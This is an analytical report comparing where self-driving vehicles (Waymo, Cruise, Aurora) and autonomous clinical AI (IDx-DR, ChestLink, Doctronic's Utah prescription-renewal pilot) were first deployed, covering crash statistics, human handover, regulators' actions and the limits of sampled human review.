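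A system can be right to hand over a hard decision and still make a mistake because the person answers wrongly. Before illegally passing a school bus in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped and asked a helper whether the bus had active signals. The helper replied "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

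People also pay less attention when they rarely find anything wrong. Where hard decisions are rare and mistakes are costly, a helper who reviews only the 800 hard decisions that the system recognises finds a mistake in about one in 20. If the system also sends 10,000 routine decisions, the helper finds a mistake in only about one in 260. If the extra reviews make helpers miss a quarter of the mistakes on hard decisions, they add $500,000 to the expected loss, and the $5 of harm that each one prevents on average no longer covers its cost.

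The driverless-vehicle companies try to prevent inattention. Tesla uses software to detect distracted helpers and audits a random sample of their work. Aurora limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace, though Interiano also reports that its helpers work 12-hour shifts. After a helper makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they have retrained. A developer can test whether such measures work by mixing in cases whose answers it knows and counting how many the helpers get wrong.

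A slow answer does little harm when an online shop is holding a refund overnight, but a patient in an ambulance may not be able to wait 40 minutes. California now requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which should end the long holds. But Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, said that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle and firefighters have to do it themselves (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

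Some settings have no safe place to stop. Smith argues that a car hasn't reached a safe state if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, and that it arguably shouldn't count as fully self-driving. Aurora's trucks should pull off the freeway if no helper responds, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that such plans assume the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. If a Waymo car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained helper can use a tool to prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

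Before relying on handover in such a setting, a developer should test whether the system can still reach a safe place from every part of the operational design domain with the helpers disconnected. Where it can't, the developer should exclude that part or keep a person on board.

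## Self-driving vehicles: which roads came first

Waymo, Cruise and Aurora all set out to build driverless vehicles, but they started on different kinds of roads.

| Developer | First driverless service for the public or paying customers | Main stated reason | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suburban Phoenix, 2020 | Expand step by step from conditions it understands | Arizona's permissive rules, dry weather |
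| Cruise | San Francisco, 2022, at night and up to 30 mph | A harder city teaches faster | Demand for taxis, limits in its California permits |
| Aurora | Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston, 2025 | Freight is a large market with good margins | Texas law, California's ban on heavy driverless trucks |

All three choices depended on law, weather and money as well as safety, so none of them clearly shows whether a developer should start where hard decisions are rare or where mistakes do little harm.

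### Waymo in suburban Phoenix

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The Phoenix suburbs have wide, straight streets, few pedestrians and little rain, so Waymo started where hard decisions were probably rare.

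When Google began testing in the Phoenix area in 2016, it said that desert heat and dust would show how its sensors coped with extreme conditions. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) describes a step-by-step approach instead, in which the company makes sure it understands a new environment, and what its system can do there, before it expands.

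The law also gave Waymo a reason to start in Arizona. The state's governor invited companies to test there in 2015, and in 2018 he expressly allowed cars with nobody inside. California did not issue permits for testing without a driver until 2018, and companies could not charge for driverless rides there until 2022. Even if Waymo had preferred to start in San Francisco, it would have had to wait years to charge fares.

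### Cruise's case for the harder city

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, argued in 2017 that testing in the hardest places first would let the company build a large service sooner. He cited Cruise's published event counts for San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs. If hard decisions are 20 times as frequent in San Francisco, a car meets as many in 1,000 miles there as in 20,000 miles around Phoenix. A developer that needs examples of double-parked lorries and jaywalkers will collect them much faster in San Francisco.

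A city with frequent hard decisions is a good place to test a self-driving car with an employee at the wheel, because the employee catches most mistakes before they do harm. Without the employee, the car meets just as many hard decisions, but each mistake can injure someone. A developer can therefore test in a hard city such as San Francisco and open its first driverless service in an easier one such as Phoenix. Waymo did roughly that, and tested in San Francisco for years before carrying the public there.

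Cruise narrowed the conditions its cars drove in when it removed their drivers. Its first California permit for driverless service allowed it to run only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. The speed limit made crashes less severe, because a car at 30 miles an hour has a little over half the energy it would have at 40.

The effect of driving at night is less clear, because there are fewer cars and pedestrians but people crash far more often per mile. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, which compares crash records with hourly traffic counts in four areas, puts human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. at two to five times the general average on weekdays and 2.5 to six times at weekends. Some of the increase comes from drivers who are drunk or falling asleep. A computer does not have those problems, but a driverless car still has to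 share the road with those drivers, so a developer that counted only the traffic would underestimate how many hard decisions arise at night.

### The October 2023 crash

In August 2023, California's regulators allowed Cruise to charge for rides at any hour. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, half an hour before paid rides could have begun under the old night-time limits, a human driver in downtown San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

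On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what it knew about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later, and Vogt resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

The choice of San Francisco was partly to blame. Pedestrians are much more likely to end up under a car in a busy downtown than on a suburban arterial, so testing there made this fault more likely to hurt someone early on. Vogt had argued that a hard city exposes a system's weaknesses sooner. San Francisco did expose this one, but by then Cruise had no driver in the car to stop it from moving again.

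The mistake that made the injuries worse, though, would presumably have happened after the same collision in Phoenix. The software misclassified the collision and then followed a rule to get out of traffic. Pulling over is usually a safe default, but with a person under the car it was the most dangerous thing the car could do, so Cruise needed to test that manoeuvre as carefully as any other decision.

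Cruise lost its permits because of how its management handled a terrible crash. Staff played a video of the crash to regulators but did not tell them that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that internet trouble may have kept officials from seeing the whole video, and that the staff had not intended to deceive them. The lawyers still blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

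Waymo was carrying passengers in San Francisco under the same regulators as Cruise, and it kept its permits. It had more years of driverless operation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of management, but it does show that a company could start a service in San Francisco and keep operating. Cruise's closure is also weak evidence against starting there, because General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, attributed its decision to growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

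Comparing Cruise's and Waymo's crash rates on the same streets would be useful, but IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise. It counted 50 Cruise crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough for a person to report to the police. However, federal rules do not require companies to report their mileage, and IIHS had mileage only for Waymo.

### Crash records in easy and hard cities

IIHS was able to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its researchers started with crash reports that self-driving companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was switched off. That left 736 crashes, and they judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles. Their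 crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of people driving in the same places over the same period, who covered about 222 billion miles.

Because the estimate rests on only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would report, which adds uncertainty. People don't report about half of all crashes, including many they are legally required to report, so the comparison probably understates the human crash rate and is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

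The results vary widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though Waymo had driven little there. These differences support the view that San Francisco is harder for the system and that Waymo was right to expect its best results in Phoenix.

A developer that wants to prevent the most harm needs to know the human crash rate in each city as well as the percentage reduction. If people crash 2.2 times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, a 35 per cent reduction in San Francisco prevents about as many crashes per mile as a 76 per cent reduction in Phoenix, so the higher percentage doesn't show that the cars did more good in Phoenix.

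Waymo's own researchers estimated the human crash rate more carefully, comparing 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, on the same days of the week and at the same hours. The hours matter because Waymo's cars do four times as much of their driving overnight as people do. The study, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found that Waymo was in 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have been. More than half of the avoided crashes, 189, would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when people drive badly. Waymo has an interest in the result, but IIHS, which does not, used a different method and found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

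Waymo now reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may not show how safe the present system is. Those miles are even less informative about freeways. The IIHS data end in 2024, when only employees could take driverless freeway trips. The public had been taking such trips for about half a year when Waymo paused them in May 2026.

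### Why freeways came late

Many self-driving projects, including Tesla's, began on freeways because a car there has to stay in its lane and keep its distance but rarely meets a pedestrian, a cyclist or a four-way junction (Lee, 2025, *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*). Google's cars could already drive on freeways in 2013 with an employee watching. But Waymo didn't offer driverless freeway rides to the public until 12 November 2025, five years after it began carrying people on the streets of Phoenix.

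Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told reporters that freeway driving without a human backup is "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025)). A system that handles 9,999 of every 10,000 freeway miles correctly is very useful with an employee at the wheel, who has to step in for a hard decision only about once every 10,000 miles. Without the employee, the system's mistake on that one mile may kill someone.

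Waymo had a strong commercial reason to solve freeway driving. Lee describes a 2023 race across greater Phoenix in which a Tesla took the freeway and finished a 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo on ordinary streets took nearly 55. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that freeways would help Waymo compete with taxis and ride-hailing companies. A service that takes twice as long as Uber will struggle to attract passengers in a city as spread out as Phoenix or Los Angeles.

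Waymo expanded to freeways in stages. Its employees began taking driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in 2024 and in Los Angeles early in 2025. GovTech's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports* reports that engineers used a closed course to stage an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes, then varied such events in simulation. They also made one of the car's two computers fail to check that the other could drive it to an exit. According to Axios, reporters saw video of cars coping with floods, skidding vehicles and animals on the road, and a Waymo engineer told them the team had made sure the system "can handle them all".

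### Safer per mile, harder to open

Waymo found that people in the 50 largest urban areas in the United States are in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A driverless system therefore has to be safer on freeways than on streets to match human drivers, even though the lower crash rate seems to make freeways the better starting place for a cautious developer. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.15 on streets, and a driverless system has 0.8 on both. The system would have 30 per cent fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers on streets but 60 per cent more on freeways.

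Freeways also have a low death rate because people seldom crash on them, even though the crashes are worse. A car at 65 miles an hour has 4.7 times the energy it has at 30. If a freeway crash is three times as likely to kill someone as a street crash, people must crash about seven times as often per mile on streets to produce the 2.3-fold difference in deaths per mile. Wendy Ju, a Cornell professor quoted in San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time*, likewise says that freeways are more controlled but that their speeds make the risk sharper. So a driverless car that makes as many serious mistakes per mile on a freeway as it does in town will kill more people on the freeway.

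Whether freeways or streets are riskier also depends on the unit. If traffic averages 60 miles an hour on freeways and 20 on streets, an hour on the freeway carries about 1.3 times the risk of a fatal crash as an hour on streets, because the car covers three times the distance. For a passenger crossing Phoenix, the fair unit is the trip. If both routes are 21 miles long, the freeway is faster and, with a human driver, less than half as risky.

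Handing over to a human also helps less on a freeway, where a car at 65 miles an hour covers 95 feet every second and stopping in a traffic lane may cause a crash. The system therefore has to get more of its hard decisions right by itself.

A vehicle that drives on freeways also gets less practice at hard decisions. Waymo (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes, which is so rare and dangerous that it is very difficult to test on real roads. Engineers can simulate thousands of versions of such an event, but only if they have thought of it, and only as realistically as they can model other drivers. Freeway driving may leave a developer's assumptions untested for months, while driving on ordinary streets corrects them every day. This is the weakness in choosing a setting because hard decisions are rare there.

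### The closed lanes

When crews close freeway lanes for roadworks with cones, signs and barriers, drivers have to work out where they may go. Waymo cars got this hard but fairly ordinary decision wrong on 18 May 2026, when they drove into closed sections, and the company soon paused its freeway service in response. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post on X, which said that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

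In June Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis, which mostly means updating their software. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July.

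The mistakes continued on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. Potter reports that an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo had worked closely with the Highway Patrol before the freeway launch, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025), so it had access to official advice.

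California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It found that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in every market that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still carries passengers on city streets and tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

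On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. On 28 November Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the filing on closed lanes listed 11 entries but no final fix. The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

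Accounts of the last few days before the ban conflict. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) cites the federal recall notice and counts at least eight entries into closures between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins writes that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that three more cars entered a closure a few days later. But the DMV dates its own three-car incident to 5 November, the day before the change. Either Wilkins has the order wrong, or there were two three-car incidents within about a week and the change didn't prevent the second.

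Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in six weeks. The fleet was already driving about 4 million miles a week earlier in 2026. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, the cars made this mistake about once every 220,000 freeway miles. At that rate, a person who drives 10,000 freeway miles a year would make it once in 22 years. If the cars met a closure every 2,000 freeway miles, they handled about 109 out of 110 correctly. The tenth and the 2,000 miles are guesses, but even with quite different ones the system would look excellent on average, though its cars were still entering closed lanes nearly twice a week.

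Waymo's cars share software, and three of them made the same mistake at the same closure, though the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt, but injury counts are a poor measure of danger after so few incidents, because whether a car hits a worker depends on where the worker happens to be standing.

The DMV in effect applied a loss ceiling. It left the cars on city streets, where Waymo's average record is good, and removed them from the one setting where a known fault could kill several people. Trips that would have used the freeway now take longer and run on streets where human drivers have more than twice as many fatal crashes per mile, so the ban may increase the risk to passengers while it protects road workers. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which effect is larger without its crash rate on each kind of road. But road workers,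 unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to robotaxis, and Waymo had already tried one fix that failed. The ban therefore seems justified, particularly since Waymo can go on collecting experience with a specialist ready to brake.

Safety engineer Phil Koopman and others have been trying to explain why a company that can handle dense cities would have trouble on the interstate. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes The Verge's summary of the industry's old assumption that freeways would be easy because they have "no jaywalkers, no unprotected left turns". Those force hard decisions in city driving, but a developer that knows freeways lack them still has to find out which hard decisions arise on freeways.

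### Aurora's trucks

Aurora began with the kind of driving that Waymo has had to stop. It was founded in 2017 to build a driving system for cars and trucks, and in 2020 it decided to put trucks first. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, who had earlier led Google's self-driving project, gave mainly commercial reasons: freight was the largest market, it had the best margins, and its customers' demands were the easiest to meet.

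Control over the route also affects safety. A robotaxi company has to go more or less where its passengers ask. Aurora could begin with about 200 miles of one freeway, between terminals near Dallas and Houston, and at first its trucks ran only by day and in good weather. It can check a single route for roadworks before a truck leaves and hold the load if the road looks doubtful. Waiting is a safe and inexpensive default, but Aurora has to choose it while the truck is still at the terminal. Once a truck is moving, Aurora has the same trouble as Waymo in finding somewhere safe to stop, and a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 16 times as much as a robotaxi.

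Regulation influenced the choice of state. Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 without a special permit, while California banned driverless trucks over 10,000 pounds until its new rules in 2026. Texas also has heavy freight traffic and little snow.

The first trucks ran without anyone in the driver's seat in spring 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in that seat at the request of PACCAR, the trucks' manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said the observer was not there to drive and that its system didn't need one. The trucks still drove themselves, but a person who can reach the brake may make a mistake less harmful. Later that year, Aurora began driving at night and added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso.

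By January 2026 Aurora had driven about 250,000 driverless miles and reported no collisions caused by its system. This is a good start, but the record is too short to show that Aurora has solved the problem that stopped Waymo. If Aurora's trucks entered closed lanes as often as Waymo's cars did, by the rough estimate above, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without entering one.

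## Clinical AI: which medical decisions came first

Most medical AI advises a clinician. A program may outline a shadow on a scan, but a radiologist decides whether it is a tumour. Far fewer systems act alone, so that a patient can get a test result or a prescription that no clinician has looked at. Three of these systems started with quite different decisions.

| System | What it decides alone | What it excludes | Cases that go to a clinician | Would a later check catch a miss? |
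|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (US, 2018) | Whether photographs show diabetic eye disease | Patients with eye symptoms, known eye disease or a pregnancy | About 3 in 10 in its trial | Often, if the patient returns next year |
| ChestLink (Europe, 2022) | That a chest X-ray is normal | Any X-ray that might be abnormal | About 9 in 10 in a Danish study | Only if something prompts another X-ray |
| Doctronic (Utah, 2026) | Whether to renew a prescription | New drugs, dose changes, controlled drugs, injections | 28 per cent, though doctors also reviewed the rest | Perhaps, at a blood test or the next visit |

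### The regulators' risk categories

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a way to rank medical software by risk. The ranking depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what people use the software's output for, with Category IV being the riskiest.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step | Output informs |
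|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if a wrong or late decision could kill or permanently disable the patient, as with a stroke. Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone acts directly on its output, *drives* care if it helps a clinician choose the next test or treatment, and *informs* care if it only adds background. Diabetic eye disease is serious but rarely an emergency, so a program that diagnoses it would be in category III.

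The categories reflect how much harm a mistake could do, but not how often hard decisions arise. They account for a clinician's check only indirectly, since it may move a program from the first column to the second. One product can also span several categories. Doctronic can renew both hay-fever tablets and blood thinners that prevent strokes, which would put it in category II for one patient and III or IV for another. A developer choosing where to start should therefore categorise each drug separately.

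### Screening eyes for diabetic damage

Dhar's map would leave predicting diabetes to people, but detecting damage that diabetes has already done to the eye is easier because the damage is visible in a photograph. High blood sugar can harm the small vessels of the retina, and treatment can usually save a patient's sight if doctors find the damage in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a program called IDx-DR to look for this damage without a doctor reading the images. An assistant at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

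Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and published the results in 2018. None of the patients had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the staff who photographed their eyes had no experience of doing so. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the correct answers.

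Both the program and the specialists reached a result for 819 people. The program found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. The researchers had set targets in advance of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The program could not read the photographs of another 33 people. If they were also sent to a specialist, about 32 per cent of all patients would be referred. Roughly a quarter of the people the program flagged did not need to see a specialist.

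The program wrongly cleared 25 people, or one in 23 of those it cleared. Retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, so most of them could still be diagnosed in time at next year's screening. If 60 per cent return and the program detects the disease in 87 per cent of those, it will find about half of the 25. The real figure may be lower, because the program may miss the same lesions again.

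The FDA's exclusions make this second chance more useful. The program is not for people with blurred vision or floaters, who may not be able to wait a year for the next check, or for pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly. Developers elsewhere can likewise exclude cases in which harm would come before the next check. But the yearly check doesn't help with diseases the program isn't designed to detect. A patient with glaucoma may get a negative result from the screening and skip the full eye examination that would have found it.

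### Reporting only the normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European approval in 2022. It writes a final report only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit therefore didn't need the program to tell one disease from another, which is where most of the hard decisions in reading an X-ray arise.

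In a 2023 study, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran the program on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The program correctly held back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent, but it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Radiologists would therefore still have read about 91 per cent of the X-rays.

The program had a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent, but it would have issued only 130 reports, and ten of them would have been wrong. One of those ten patients had an abnormality that the researchers classed as critical. The error rate was high because nearly three-quarters of the X-rays were abnormal. If a clinic sent 1,000 X-rays, of which only 100 were abnormal, and the program performed as well on each kind as it did in the study, it would report about 253 and get about one wrong. A clinic with mostly healthy patients is therefore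 a much better first setting than a hospital, because the program can report more of the X-rays and fewer of its reports are wrong. The calculation may overstate the clinic's advantage, though, since abnormalities there may be fainter and easier to miss.

The Danish radiologists' original reports flagged only 72 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, so the human alternative was imperfect too. The radiologists may have left out findings they thought too minor to mention, in which case the figure somewhat understates how many abnormalities they spotted.

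An abnormality missed on a chest X-ray may be an old scar or an early lung cancer. Unlike a diabetic patient, someone whose chest X-ray is reported as normal has no repeat scheduled, so a small tumour can grow until it causes symptoms. A hospital could have a radiologist check a random sample of the program's normal reports. This would show how often the program is wrong, but it would help only the few patients in the sample.

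### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

Doctronic, an American start-up, chose to automate a treatment decision. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask its chatbot to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title.

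A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program checks this against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The prescription can go to a pharmacy if the answers fit clinical guidelines, but the program refers the case to a doctor if they conflict or raise a concern. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

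Prescribing normally requires a licence. Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the program's renewals. It also waived some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The state did not waive privacy law or a patient's right to sue.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

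The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and several drugs that prevent blood clots. It left out controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the memorandum, it also left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself names a kidney test as relevant.

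Under the agreement, doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

- for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy;
- for the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards;
- from then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a 10 per cent sample, which would be a much weaker check. Even the check described in the agreement can detect only fairly common mistakes. If the first 250 patients have one renewal each and none is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be 1.2 per cent. If none of the full 1,250 is unsafe, it could still be 0.24 per cent. In the third phase, if ten of the program's 10,000 monthly renewals are dangerous, the reviewers will on average see at most one of them.

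### The first results

In May, Utah published data from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and handed over the other 28 per cent. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of all recommended renewals.

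Out of 1,000 requests, the program would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would accept about 655 of these, the second would accept another 43, and neither would accept the remaining 22 or so. The program would hand over the other 280, and doctors would agree with that decision in about 193 cases and consider it too cautious in about 87.

The 97 per cent figure is probably too high, because second doctors reviewed only the cases to which the first had objected. They would presumably have objected to some of the 655 cases that the first doctors accepted. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the program as often as with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but two doctors who see only the same incomplete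 information can agree and both be wrong.

The published reports don't give the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the program would have recommended about 180 renewals, and both doctors would have held back on about five of those. In that case, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. Commentary in October 2026 still relied on the May figures, including *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026), which warns that agreement with doctors doesn't show that automated renewals prevent harmful drug reactions.

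About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement between the program and a doctor, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". But doctors were approving every renewal before it went out, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the program would be alone. Outside testers also found weaknesses in how the program handles users who try to trick it. The office thinks these are unlikely to harm ordinary users and says hard limits prevent the program from dispensing controlled drugs.

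### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the program was live, and that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment. They warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

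The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The department also complained that the board should have discussed its letter in a public meeting. The response is a good argument against stopping the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's main worry about what happens when doctors no longer approve renewals in advance.

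The board got some of what it wanted. In May the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on three of the anti-clotting drugs answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and have current laboratory results on file. The state's slides list one drug as removed, but Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that several were. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

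Doctronic's founders call their original list "very conservative" and hope to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce the 87 needless handovers in every 1,000 requests, but the program would also approve some of the 193 requests that needed a doctor, unless it became better at identifying them. The state welcomed the program's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

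### The FDA's hands-off approach

The FDA required IDx-DR's developer to run a trial before the program could screen patients, but Doctronic launched with no published data on prescription renewals. Its only study compared the program's diagnoses with doctors' in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The leading diagnoses matched in 81 per cent of cases, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

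States license doctors, and the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic considers its program part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the state, but some experts think the program is a device. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

The FDA has shown little wish to intervene. KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency announced lighter oversight of digital health products on 6 January 2026, the date the medical board gives for Utah's agreement with Doctronic. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as wanting the agency to "get out of the way". Makary had resigned by mid-May, according to AJMC's *5 Key Regulatory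 Shifts From Makary's Era at the FDA* (2026), but in July Perrone still described the agency's approach as hands-off.

Bressman, writing for the health-policy institute Penn LDI, argues that the FDA's system suits products with a finite set of tasks, whereas one generative model can interpret tests, set doses and counsel patients. But Doctronic's renewals are a narrow task with a fixed list of drugs, so a regulator could require a trial of that task alone, much as the FDA did for eye screening.

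### Whether a renewal is an easy decision

Doctronic says in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello agrees that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, and thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis. Most renewals are therefore probably easy decisions.

The hard decisions involve patients whose medical situation has changed since the last prescription. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told Perrone that when he sees a patient after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice a worsening illness.

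Patients can tell a chatbot about bleeding or a new pregnancy, but not about a problem they don't know they have. Kidneys can fail slowly without symptoms, and a drug that was safe last year may then build up in the body. The pharmacy record won't show this either, because it lists the drugs a patient collected but not test results, blood pressure or a doctor's notes. The program may therefore treat such a request as routine and never hand it over to a doctor.

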